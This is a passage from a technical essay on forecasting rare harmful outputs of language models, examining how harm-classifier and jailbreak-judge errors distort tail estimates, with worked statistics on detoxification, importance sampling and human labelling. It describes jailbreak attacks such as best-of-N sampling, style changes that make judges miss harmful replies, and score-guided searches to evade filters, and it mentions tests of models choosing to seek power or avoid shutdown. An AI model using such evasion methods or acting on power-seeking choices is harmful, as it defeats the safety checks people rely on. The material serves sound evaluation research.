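The exponential case matters because the Gumbel-tail line assumes an exponential tail, and Zhou found tail indices near zero for two of four models' logits. An exponential tail in the scores could come from either harm or the classifier's error. If it came from harm, and the error had a lighter tail, average harm would rise point for point with very high scores. If it came from the error, and harm had a lighter tail, average harm would level off. The fitted line would look the same in both cases, so the scores alone can't show which is true.

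Kwa and colleagues tested whether the scores from two reward models have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and used the larger one, Starling 7B, to score 16,000 replies written by Llama 7B-chat as well. The scores for the replies looked approximately normal, as did the smaller model's scores for the random sequences. Starling's scores for the random sequences were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. When the researchers deliberately searched for high-scoring sequences, they found only modest rewards. They concluded that the tails were probably light.

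They measured the tails of the scores, though, not of the errors. If harm and error are independent, a light-tailed score implies a light-tailed error. If they aren't, even light-tailed errors can make selection by score useless. In a counterexample from the same paper, true value is normal with a variance of 1. The error averages zero at every level of true value, but its variance is 4 when the true value is between −1 and 1, and the error is zero otherwise. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the selected items falls back to zero. A harm classifier would behave this way if it scored blatant abuse accurately but occasionally gave ordinary text an extremely high score.

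Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a worse case, in which the largest errors tend to occur where true value is lowest. With one choice of tail, doubling a high threshold cuts the average true value to a quarter, so the average approaches its minimum as the threshold rises.

### How selection, training and search change the errors

Selecting the highest of many scores doesn't change the outputs, so a calibration curve measured on the same population should still hold at each score it covers. But the classifier's errors on the selected outputs no longer average zero, and the highest scores may be higher than any labelled text's score.

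Taking the highest score for each prompt also changes the calibration curve. Suppose half the prompts are hostile, and 10% of their continuations are harmful and score 0.9. The other half are mild, and 1% of their continuations are harmless but also score 0.9. No other continuation scores that high. Among all continuations that score 0.9, 91% are harmful. If the model writes 25 continuations per prompt and only the highest-scoring one counts, 93% of hostile prompts and 22% of mild ones reach 0.9, so only 81% of the highest-scoring continuations at 0.9 are harmful. With 1,000 continuations per prompt, nearly every prompt reaches 0.9, so rare errors on mild prompts count as much as common harm on hostile ones, and the share falls to 50%.

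Training a model to get low scores removes harm that the classifier recognizes, but the classifier's errors on harmless text may vary as much as before. If the variance of harm falls from 1 to 0.25 while the variance of the error stays at 1, the fraction in the normal formula drops from 0.5 to 0.2. An output that scores 5 above the mean score is then expected to be only 1 above the mean harm.

Training a model to get high scores, as developers do with reward models, can exploit errors in the scores directly. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the scores have a heavy tail, a model can raise its average score without limit by producing extremely high-scoring outputs slightly more often, while the overall distribution of its outputs barely changes. When the heavy tail comes from error, true quality need not improve at all. In an earlier experiment by Gao and colleagues, quality fell as training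 against small reward models continued. Kwa and colleagues think this most likely happened because errors depend on quality, since the reward models they measured had light tails.

When an adversary uses a classifier's scores to guide a search, how often the classifier errs on ordinary text is almost irrelevant. An error that affects one output in a trillion won't appear in any test, but someone who keeps adjusting a prompt in response to the scores may find it. Researchers who want to demonstrate a successful attack may end up with harmless text that scores high, while a user who wants to evade a filter looks for harmful text that scores low. In both cases, the classifier's errors at a given score no longer match its errors on the texts used to calibrate it.

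### What remained above 0.75 after detoxification

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) found early evidence of the effect of training. They took a 1.4-billion-parameter language model that DeepMind had trained on web text and tried three ways of making it less toxic. First, they retrained it on web text without the documents that Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, which left 85%, 57% or 22% of the data. Second, they filtered its outputs with a separate classifier based on the language model BERT. They sampled up to four continuations and stopped at the first that scored below 0.01, or kept the lowest-scoring one if none did. Third, they steered the model with PPLM.

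The table gives Perspective's results for 25 continuations per prompt.

| Intervention | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Same, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Same, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Training filter at 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Training filter at 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Training filter at 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
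| Output filter | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| PPLM | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Training filter at 0.05 and output filter | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| All three | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Welbl and colleagues then collected human ratings for 300 continuations from each setting, with at least three people rating each text. A random sample would have contained few high scores, so they took 15% of the texts from those scoring above 0.75 and another 15% from those scoring between 0.5 and 0.75. They weighted the ratings to correct for this oversampling when they calculated averages.

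The average human rating and the average Perspective score fell roughly together, so the interventions did reduce toxicity. But among continuations that scored above 0.75, the gap between Perspective's scores and the raters' judgements widened as the interventions became stronger. After the strongest interventions, most of these continuations were false positives.

The ranking within the top band also got worse. On toxic prompts, the rank correlation between Perspective's scores and the raters' scores in that band was 0.65 for the original model and 0.13 after the strictest training filter. On non-toxic prompts it fell from −0.11 to −0.33, so the raters if anything found the higher-scoring texts less toxic. These figures are rough because the top band held only about 45 texts per setting, split between the two kinds of prompt. With all three interventions combined, the band held only three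 texts.

Over the whole range of scores, the evidence is mixed on whether training against a classifier mainly damages that classifier's own scores. The strictest training filter fits that pattern. It lowered Perspective's correlation with the raters from 0.49 to 0.30, while the correlation for BERT, which wasn't used in that filter, fell only from 0.59 to 0.54. But filtering the outputs with BERT had the opposite effect, leaving BERT's correlation at 0.62 and lowering Perspective's to 0.35. Stronger detoxification didn't always lower Perspective's correlation either, since it was 0.49 again with all three interventions.

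Some false positives have an identifiable cause. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of the original model's continuations but in 4.1% of those that scored above 0.5. With the strictest training filter, it appeared in 30.2% of continuations scoring above 0.5. The filter had removed much of the real abuse, but Perspective still overrated text that mentions gay people. Perspective also rated the filtered model as more toxic on prompts in African-American English than on prompts in white-aligned English (a toxicity probability of 0.22 against 0.14), while human raters found no clear difference.

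Classifier error explains only part of the disagreement. The raters often disagreed with one another, especially about sarcasm, quotations and news about violence. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.48, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They also judged whether a continuation added to the toxicity of its prompt, which isn't quite what Perspective estimates.

### Judges of jailbroken replies

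Automated judges have similar problems when they score replies to jailbreak attacks. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu et al., 2024) compared nine automated judges with human raters. The researchers applied 17 attacks to 60 forbidden requests and collected replies from four language models, one of which had no safety training. Five people rated each of 1,361 replies, and the researchers took the median rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The table shows seven of the nine judges.

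| Judge | Average score minus human rating | Average size of error on replies that people rated above 0 | Rank correlation with people over attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 0.484 | 0.372 | −0.394 |
| GPT-4 Judge | 0.208 | 0.212 | 0.157 |
| PAIR's judge | 0.152 | 0.224 | 0.249 |
| OpenAI moderation (flagged or not) | −0.161 | 0.761 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.013 | 0.239 | 0.819 |
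| StrongREJECT, fine-tuned | −0.023 | 0.244 | 0.900 |
| StrongREJECT, prompted | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.846 |

Most of the older judges overstated harm because they gave credit to any reply that didn't refuse. Attacks that get past a model's safety training often also make its answers worse, so the model may agree to help and then write something useless. Souly and colleagues confirmed this by applying the attacks to harmless exam questions, where GPT-4o tended to score lower under the attacks that were best at preventing refusals. The prompted StrongREJECT judge gives a refusal zero and otherwise averages ratings of how specific and how convincing the reply is, so empty replies score low.

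A judge can be accurate on average but inaccurate on the highest-scoring outputs. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests judges on outputs that another judge had already selected. The researchers used five attack methods, including unaltered requests, on four open models. The fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge scored the replies, and people labelled only the 6,642 that scored above 0.5. The researchers then compared these labels with four other judges' verdicts on a subset that was half harmful and half harmless.

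The four judges were right 53% or 57% of the time on average (the paper gives both figures), when guessing would give 50%. Changing the decision threshold didn't help much. On replies from Llama-3.1-8B, one judge, JailJudge, had an area under the curve between 0.48 and 0.64 depending on the attack, where 0.5 is chance.

It is unclear what share of the replies StrongREJECT selected were actually harmful. The paper reports 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless replies but gives their shares as 78% and 22%, the reverse of what the counts imply. It also reports that the more harmful the rating, the fewer replies received it, which fits the counts. If the counts are right, 22% of the high-scoring replies were harmful.

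One of the attacks, best-of-N, samples up to 10,000 replies to slightly altered versions of a request and keeps the one that a judge rates most harmful. Even a judge with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about ten of 10,000 harmless replies, so the attack would appear to succeed on almost every request. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks before the researchers corrected for false positives and the lowest afterwards. For the attacks that improve a prompt step by step, people didn't judge later replies to be more harmful than earlier ones.

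Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, got a much more favourable result on two sets of human-labelled replies that had not been selected by a judge's score. The best of the six judges was JADES, which splits a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time on one set and 95.2% on the other. The HarmBench classifier was right 88.3% of the time on the first set, but only 45% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B's replies to plain requests in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

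Selection can explain much of this gap. Mu's first set includes refusals, which are easy to classify, whereas StrongREJECT's threshold had removed nearly all the easy harmless cases from the other study. A judge that agreed with StrongREJECT about every reply would get exactly 50% on the balanced subset, however accurate it was elsewhere. Mu's second set has no refusals, and the weaker judges' flags were less reliable on it. The JailbreakBench judge was right 85.5% of the time, compared with 78% for a judge that never flagged anything, but only 64.7% of the replies it flagged were successful attacks.

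A forecaster who fits a tail uses only the highest-scoring outputs, so *A Coin Flip for Safety* is the closer match to that setting, although most of its replies came from deliberate attacks. Scoring the top outputs again with a second judge is a limited check because judges share errors. One judge's accuracy dropped from 54% to 17% on replies that all the other judges had got wrong. Some of those replies may have had wrong human labels, which would make every judge appear to fail. But averaging the judges' scores didn't produce a clear relation to the human ratings either.

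The researchers recommend collecting several high-scoring replies per request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of high-scoring replies are harmful and errors are independent, ten of them have a 92% chance of including at least one harmful reply. Errors on the same request are probably not independent, so the real chance is likely to be lower.

### Harmful outputs with low scores

The classifier can also make the opposite error and give harmful outputs low scores, so they don't appear in the tail of high scores. Suppose one output in 10,000 contains calm, usable instructions for a poison, and the classifier gives such outputs a logit of about −5. A test of 1,000 outputs has about a 10% chance of including one. Even if it does, that output is below the worked example's fitting threshold of −3.0, so it doesn't change the fitted line. The forecast that 32 in 100,000 outputs will score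 above 0.5 would omit about ten sets of poison instructions, and a larger test wouldn't correct this.

OpenAI's moderation service made this kind of error in Souly and colleagues' comparison. It rarely flagged harmless replies. With a flag counted as 1 and no flag as 0, their average score was 0.019. On replies that people rated above 0, its average error was 0.761, so it must have missed most of them. Mu points out that a reply may fulfil a harmful request in neutral language.

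Changing only the style of a harmful output can lower its score. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that style changes raised some judges' miss rates by as much as 24 percentage points on the same dataset. Deliberate changes to the outputs made some judges classify every harmful one as safe.

Detoxification can concentrate the remaining harm among low-scoring outputs. Welbl and colleagues' output filter accepted any continuation that BERT scored below 0.01, so it would immediately accept a toxic continuation that BERT missed but usually replace one that BERT detected with a milder alternative. The highest scores would fall whether the model had stopped producing harmful text or now produced mainly the kind that the classifier misses, so a forecaster who looks only at those scores can't tell which has happened.

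### When the ranking is still useful

Scores are more dependable for comparing averages than for ordering the most extreme outputs, because independent errors largely cancel over hundreds of texts. Perspective's average scores ranked Welbl and colleagues' detoxified models much as human raters did. In the StrongREJECT comparison, the three judges with rank correlations above 0.8 ranked the attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo nearly as people did, although each had an average error of about 0.2 on replies with some harm. Averaging doesn't remove errors that affect one model or attack more than another. The search for refusal phrases had a negative rank correlation (−0.394), so it tended to rank the attacks that people rated as more effective somewhat lower.

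Scores are also useful for choosing which outputs people should read, provided the errors have a light tail and vary no more than harm does. Under the normal model with equal variances, the top 1% of outputs by score contains far more serious harm than a random 1%, even though the order within it is mostly noise. Choosing by score works best for a single kind of harm and for a model that nobody has trained or attacked using the same classifier. If the errors have a heavy tail, a reviewer may do better to read some outputs from below the very top. In the example above, average harm was 2.3 for scores above 5 but only 1.1 for scores above 20.

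## Can forecasts avoid the score by using the probability of a harmful output?

A forecaster can fit the tail to elicitation probabilities instead of scores. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that one sampled answer to it is harmful. The classifier then has to do no more than label each answer as harmful or not, so the spacing of its scores no longer matters.

The forecast also has a definite meaning. If the forecast elicitation probability for the riskiest of 100,000 queries is 0.2, one in five answers to that query should be harmful.

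Using the probability of a harmful output discards severity, because each output counts only as harmful or not. Angell and colleagues give the example of a reply that describes in general terms how people forge identity documents. The five-level StrongREJECT judge scores it 0.75, which is their cutoff for harm, so it counts as much as a complete guide would.

### Three stand-ins for harm

Jones and colleagues tested this approach on requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological threats. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 queries on each topic, and the researchers removed any query that contained the key word of the answer. They used three stand-ins for harm instead of judging whether each answer would help someone make a weapon.

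One alternative to the classifier score is the probability that the model replies with a particular harmful sentence. A single pass through the network gives this probability, without sampling or a classifier. But it leaves out every other wording of the same content. A model might give the same harmful instructions in half of its answers to a query and still almost never produce that exact sentence. The measure may also rank queries wrongly, because a short sentence is a more likely reply to a query that calls for one line than to a query that calls for a long guide.

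Another stand-in was the probability of the keyword that carries the information, such as "bleach" in a sentence about chlorine gas, given the words before it. This takes as little compute and gives larger probabilities. But the words before the keyword are already part of an answer, so the measure leaves out the chance that the model would have refused. It describes the risk from an attacker who can write the start of the model's reply.

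For the remaining stand-in, the researchers sampled whole answers and counted those that contained the keyword anywhere. This is the closest of the three to the real risk, because it allows for refusals and different wordings. It is also a crude classifier, because it counts a warning never to mix bleach with other cleaners as harmful and misses correct instructions that use another name for the ingredient. Some of the keywords are ordinary words, such as "red", "flow" and "reverse", which could easily appear in a refusal.

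### From 900 queries to 90,000

Most of the experiments used the two low-compute stand-ins. In the main experiment, Jones and colleagues fitted the Gumbel-tail line to the ten riskiest of 100 to 1,000 queries and forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. Their comparison method, the log-normal baseline, fits a normal distribution to the transformed probabilities of all the test queries, so it extrapolates from typical queries as well as risky ones.

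The table gives each method's average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| What they forecast | Gumbel-tail line | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of the harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries whose keyword probability passes a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance that the sentence appears at least once | 1.3 | 2.5 |
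| Highest probability of choosing a misaligned answer | 0.06 | 0.12 |

The line was better in every row, but its average error of 1.7 powers of ten is still a factor of about 50. When the researchers extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, compared with 72% over all the sizes they tried. If the 72% and the average error of 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were wrong by more than three powers of ten on average. These large misses mostly involve tiny probabilities, because the average error in the probability itself was below 0.02.

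The line underestimated the probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. Its tendency to overshoot, described in the first section, probably explains part of this difference. Jones and colleagues consider underestimates more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

The last row of the table comes from a different experiment, in which the model answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The queries were 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The letter of the chosen option defines the behaviour, so no judge was needed. But the researchers acknowledge that a model's multiple-choice answers may not predict what it would do in practice. When they averaged over sets of ten questions, the two methods also had similar errors.

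The experiment with sampled answers is the most relevant to harm classifiers. Jones and colleagues used 10,000 queries and sampled at least 100 answers to each from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.17 orders of magnitude on average, while reusing the highest probability in the test would have been off by 0.47. This is a good result, although the largest deployment was only 10,000 queries, and the researchers had excluded topics on which some query drew the keyword more than half the time.

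Sampling also adds noise that the low-compute stand-ins don't have. With 100 answers per query, the smallest nonzero probability a researcher can measure is 1%. Suppose 1,000 queries all have a true probability of 1%. By chance, the highest measured value will usually be 5% or 6%, so the ten highest values will look like a tail that doesn't exist. Drawing fresh answers to those ten queries would remove the upward bias from their values and take little extra compute.

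### Weighted samples from a less safe model

Small probabilities take many samples to measure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* notes that an event with probability μ turns up about once in every 1/μ ordinary samples. To estimate a probability with a standard error of 10% of its value, a researcher needs about 100 harmful answers. If the probability is 1 in 10,000, that takes about a million samples for a single query.

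Angell and colleagues reduce this number with importance sampling, an old statistical technique for rare events. They sample from a less safe version of the model, which produces harmful answers more often, and then correct for having used the wrong model. Let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives answer x to a query, and q(x) the probability that the less safe model does. Let h(x) be 1 if the judge flags the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The original model's probability of a flagged answer is

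Σ p(x) · h(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · h(x),

where both sums run over all possible answers. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) changes nothing, but the right-hand side is now an average over answers from the less safe model. To estimate it, the researchers

1. sample k answers from the less safe model,
2. have the judge flag the harmful ones,
3. give each flagged answer the weight p(x)/q(x), and
4. add up the weights and divide by k.

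Suppose the original model answers a query harmfully once in 10,000 times and the less safe model does so once in five, and the less safe model is 2,000 times as likely to produce each harmful answer. Each harmful answer then has a weight of 1/2,000, or 0.0005. About 100 of 500 samples from the less safe model are harmful, so their weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct probability, 0.0001. With 500 samples from the original model, the researcher would find no harmful answers 95% of the time.

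The estimate is right on average as long as the less safe model can produce every answer that the original can. Individual estimates can still be wrong because the weights vary. If the original model gives a kind of harmful answer that the less safe model rarely gives, most samples will miss it and the estimate will usually be too low. Occasionally such an answer will appear with a very large weight and make the estimate far too high.

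Angell and colleagues tested the method on 313 harmful requests and five open models. The weighted estimates agreed with direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The comparison left out requests for which 10,000 direct samples contained no harmful answer, so it provides little evidence about much smaller probabilities. Both methods used the same judge, so their agreement shows that the weighting works but doesn't show that the flagged answers were harmful.

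The researchers also had another language model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each. Ordinary rewordings changed the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. For one request about demeaning someone because of their gender, Phi-4's estimated probability rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 0.0015. A forecast therefore depends heavily on how the test queries were worded, even if they cover the right topics.

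Angell and colleagues used 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to predict the chance that the riskiest of a number of new queries would exceed a given probability of producing a harmful output. The predictions were accurate for the other 70%. This task was easier than the one Jones and colleagues set, because a random split puts rewordings of nearly every request in both groups, and because the prediction used the observed distribution without extending it beyond the riskiest query in the test.

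Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, also use a less safe model, but they extrapolate from it to the original model instead of weighting answers. They measured how often a series of models between the two complied with a harmful request. The logarithm of this rate fell roughly in a straight line as the models approached the original, so they extended the line to estimate the original's rate. On Qwen 3 4B, this needed up to 30 times fewer samples than direct sampling and did better than importance sampling. They warn that the straight line is an observed pattern and may not hold elsewhere.

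The 30-fold saving applies to sorting requests, not to the accuracy of the estimated probabilities. Pernice and Aranguri took requests that the model had refused 100 times out of 100 and tested how well each method separated those with at least one compliant answer in 100,000 from those with none. A language model judged compliance. If it mistook refusals for compliance at a rate of one in 100,000, 63% of the requests that the model always refuses would end up in the wrong group.

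### One false flag in 10,000

All of these methods except the fixed sentence, the keyword probability and the multiple-choice questions rely on something to decide which answers are harmful. If a judge wrongly flags a share f of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag among k harmless answers is

1 − (1 − f)^k.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge that is wrong 1% of the time. After 50 attempts per request, it would report success on 39.5% of requests even if every attempt had failed. Even a judge with a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 63% chance of at least one false flag in 10,000 answers.

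Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers per request. The table shows the share of requests with at least one flagged answer, first when the model gave only its most predictable answer and then after 10,000 random samples. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the false-positive rate that would produce the 10,000-sample result if the model never gave a harmful answer and the judge's errors were spread evenly over requests.

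| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers | False-positive rate that would suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% | 1 in 1,900 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% | 1 in 7,400 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% | 1 in 9,800 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% | 1 in 32,000 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% | 1 in 51,000 |

False flags are unlikely to explain all of these results. The same judge read every answer, and if its errors were evenly spread, the Olmo result means it wrongly flagged at most about 1 in 51,000 of Olmo's harmless answers. At that rate, false flags would account for only 17.9% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B, not 74.0%. But a judge's error rate can depend on which model wrote the answers, so the limit for Olmo may not hold for Llama. Small differences in the error rate could also change the ranking of the models. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B in small samples and less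 safe after more than 1,000 samples per request, and the false-flag rates that would explain their final figures are close.

Nguyen and colleagues show that the measured success rate can depend heavily on the judge. They asked Llama 2 7B each of 50 harmful requests 100 times without any jailbreak. A search for refusal phrases counted at least one success on every request. A fine-tuned classifier did so on 80% of requests, and a language model following StrongREJECT's instructions did so on 50%. One of the researchers checked the answers by hand and informally judged the figure to be about 42%. Some of the answers without a refusal phrase were incoherent text that contained words from the request.

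Counting "at least one" makes false flags look especially bad, because the count grows with every extra sample. The proportion of flagged answers doesn't grow in this way, but it has a floor. If p is the true probability of harm and t the judge's detection rate, the formula behind the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a judged probability of

f + (t − f) · p,

a relation that *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses to adjust a safety threshold for judge error. For any judge that does better than guessing, this can't fall below f. With f at 1 in 10,000 and t at 90%, a true probability of 1 in 1,000 is almost unaffected. A true probability of 1 in 100,000 appears 11 times too high, and 1 in a million appears about 100 times too high. At such rates the correction itself is unreliable, as described earlier.

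More sampling makes the estimate of the judged probability more precise but does not lower the floor. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, make the same point about computer programs that a model rewrites until they pass a set of tests. If the tests sometimes pass a faulty program, resampling does not make this error less likely.

The floor is harmless to a tail fit if the riskiest queries are well above it. A query with an elicitation probability of 5% is dangerous whether f is 1 in 10,000 or zero. But developers most want a forecast for a model that has passed every ordinary test, and the riskiest queries in such a test may all be below the floor. If they are, the ten highest measured probabilities mostly reflect judge errors, and the fitted line extrapolates from those errors.

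Importance sampling can produce an estimate as low as Phi-4's 5 × 10⁻¹² despite the floor, because the answers come from the less safe model. Nobody has shown that a judge is anywhere near that accurate. But if the judge makes its rare mistakes on evasive replies that mainly the original model writes, a few hundred samples from the less safe model will probably contain no such mistake. The estimate may then be closer to the true probability of harm than a direct count would be, but this is luck and not evidence of the judge's accuracy. Checking the estimate directly would take hundreds of billions of samples.

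Pernice and Aranguri's method gets below the floor in a similar way. They fit a straight line to intermediate models that comply at least 1% of the time, where rare false flags hardly matter, and extend it below the point where the judged rate would level off. At very low rates, their forecast therefore relies on the trend staying linear instead of on the judge being accurate.

### Errors that repeat

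A false-positive rate is an average, and the distribution of errors over queries also matters. Suppose a researcher samples 10,000 answers to each of 1,000 queries. All ten million answers are harmless, but the judge flags 1,000 of them.

If the errors fall at random, each query gets about one false flag on average. About 63% of queries then appear to have at least one harmful answer, but the highest measured elicitation probability is only about 0.0005. If all 1,000 errors fall on a single query, only 0.1% of queries have a false flag, but that query's measured elicitation probability is 0.1. Random errors therefore mainly distort the count of queries with at least one harmful answer, and errors that repeat on the same query distort the forecast for the riskiest query.

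The judge may repeat an error across answers to the same query because those answers resemble one another. If a model responds to a question about poison with a safety warning, and the judge misclassifies that warning as instructions, it will probably make the same mistake on most of the model's answers to that question. Choosing the ten riskiest queries then selects those whose answers the judge misclassifies most consistently. The previous section describes the same selection problem for outputs.

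Some judges also give different verdicts on the same answer, because they are language models that sample their own output. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes asking the judge several times and counting a success only if every verdict is "harmful". If the judge has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging an answer each time, the chance of three wrong flags in a row is one in a million. The rule also loses some true positives, since a harmful answer that the judge flags 90% of the time would be flagged all three times only 73% of the time. The paper treats an answer that is flagged every time as actually harmful, but this holds only if the judge's errors are random, and a judge can misunderstand the same answer every time.

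Adding different judges doesn't reliably solve this. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges agreed almost unanimously on several kinds of harmful request but were consistently wrong according to the human labels. So agreement between judges, or between repeated verdicts, is weak evidence that the verdicts are correct for the queries at the very top of a tail.

Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, checked whether false flags explained the success of repeated sampling. Two people labelled 400 answers that the StrongREJECT judge had scored at 0.5 or more. The judge was correct on 59% of the flagged answers when the model had given only one, and on 54% when the model had given many and the judge had flagged only one.

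When the researchers corrected for this, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer in 50 fell only slightly, for example from 65% to 62% for one attack on Llama-3.1-8B. Most successful requests had several flagged answers, and it is unlikely that every flag was wrong. The size of the correction is uncertain, because the corrected figures for single answers imply that the judge was right nearly 80% of the time, not 59%.

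The correction also depends on how much the judge's errors repeat across answers to the same request. If the judge makes the same error on every answer to a request, the chance that all of that request's flags are false stays near 46%, however many flags there are.

### Samples and access

Measuring 1,000 elicitation probabilities with 10,000 direct samples each requires ten million answers and ten million verdicts, while fitting a tail to 1,000 scores requires 1,000 of each. Importance sampling could lower the ten million to between 500,000 and one million if the reduction that Angell and colleagues found also applies here.

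The methods that take less compute than direct sampling also need more access to the model. The fixed-sentence and keyword measures require the probabilities of individual tokens. Importance sampling as Angell and colleagues do it requires the model's weights and a less safe version of the model. Pernice and Aranguri's method also requires a less safe version. A developer has all of these for its own models, but an outside evaluator often sees only the answers. For a closed model, the evaluator may have to use direct sampling, which takes the most compute and is the most exposed to false flags.

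*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates rare probabilities using only prompts and answers, with as few as 200 evaluations. The method starts with random prompts, keeps those whose answers come closest to the behaviour of interest, varies them, and repeats these steps with a stricter threshold each time. It then multiplies the shares of prompts that pass each threshold to estimate the probability of the final event. The researchers tested it on ten open models and on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

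They measured very long answers and, on the open models, repetitive ones, which a computer can count without a judge. To apply the method to harm, a researcher would need a number for how close each harmless answer is to being harmful, and the obvious candidate is a classifier score. The prompts also come from an artificial distribution of token sequences, so the probabilities are useful for comparing models but don't estimate how often users would see the behaviour.

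*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests that precise estimates of single elicitation probabilities could improve forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues. Its method predicts when a particular token will be a model's most likely next token. Detecting this event doesn't require a judge, but the event is much narrower than a harmful answer.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* suggests a safer use for a score, because it separates the signal that guides the search from the definition of the event. A harm classifier could then direct sampling towards answers that look dangerous, while a stricter test determines which of them count. A poor score would slow the search but wouldn't change which event the forecast covers.

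## How far can human labels correct the tail?

People can check a classifier by reading some of the outputs and labelling them harmful or harmless. They can't read a million outputs, so the forecaster has to decide which ones to have labelled and how to combine those few labels with the classifier's many scores.

### Labelling by score band

The usual design is stratified sampling. The forecaster sorts the outputs into bands by score, has people label a random sample from each band, and multiplies each band's harmful share by the band's size. This allows heavier sampling at the top, where a purely random sample would find few texts, as Vidgen and colleagues and Welbl and colleagues both arranged. If band h holds N_h outputs, and people find a share p_h of its n_h labelled outputs harmful, then

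harmful outputs ≈ Σ N_h · p_h,

variance ≈ Σ N_h² · (1 − n_h/N_h) · p_h(1 − p_h)/n_h.

Take 1,000,000 outputs and a budget of 2,000 labels.

| Score | Outputs | Labelled | Found harmful | Estimated harmful | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 1,000 | 500 | 200 | 400 | 15 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 9,000 | 500 | 25 | 450 | 85 |
| Below 0.5 | 990,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 225 | 850 | 87 |

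The estimate is 850 harmful outputs, with a 95% interval from 680 to 1,020. If people had labelled 2,000 outputs picked at random from the whole million, they would have found only one or two harmful ones on average, and the estimate's standard error would have been about 650.

The interval is too narrow, though, because the formula gives the low band a standard error of zero. As in the first section's clean test, a thousand harmless labels give a 95% upper bound of about 0.3% on the harmful rate. The low band has 990,000 outputs, so it could contain about 3,000 harmful ones, three times the total number of outputs in the top band. Adding these 3,000 to the upper end of the interval gives about 4,000, nearly five times the estimate.

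Suppose the true rate in the low band is 1 in 1,000, so the band holds 990 harmful outputs. If people label 1,000 outputs from this band, there is a 37% chance that they find no harmful ones, and the estimate is then less than half the true total. If they find one, the estimate rises by 990, because each labeled output represents 990 outputs in the band. To show that the low band holds no more harmful outputs than the 400 estimated for the top band, they would have to label about 7,400 low-scoring outputs and find all of them harmless.

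### Where to spend the labels

Neyman allocation gives the most precise estimate of the total by assigning labels to each band in proportion to N_h · √(p_h(1 − p_h)), where N_h is the number of outputs in the band and p_h is the fraction that are harmful. If the low band's true rate were 1 in 10,000, it would get about 1,600 of the 2,000 labels and the top band only 79. The top band would still be sampled most heavily for its size, at 8% of its outputs compared with 0.16% of the low band's. A forecaster who mainly wants to know what the highest scores mean would do better to label the whole top band.

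The rule requires knowing the harm rates that the labels are meant to estimate, so Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, consider it generally infeasible for monitoring deployed models. They give each band labels in proportion to its size, but within a band they favour the items most likely to be errors and weight the results to compensate. On a set of handwritten digits where the model was wrong 0.99% of the time, 100 labels chosen this way gave an estimate with about a ninth of the squared error from 100 random labels. The lowest error rate among their six datasets was 0.44%, so the results don't cover harm at a rate of 1 in 100,000.

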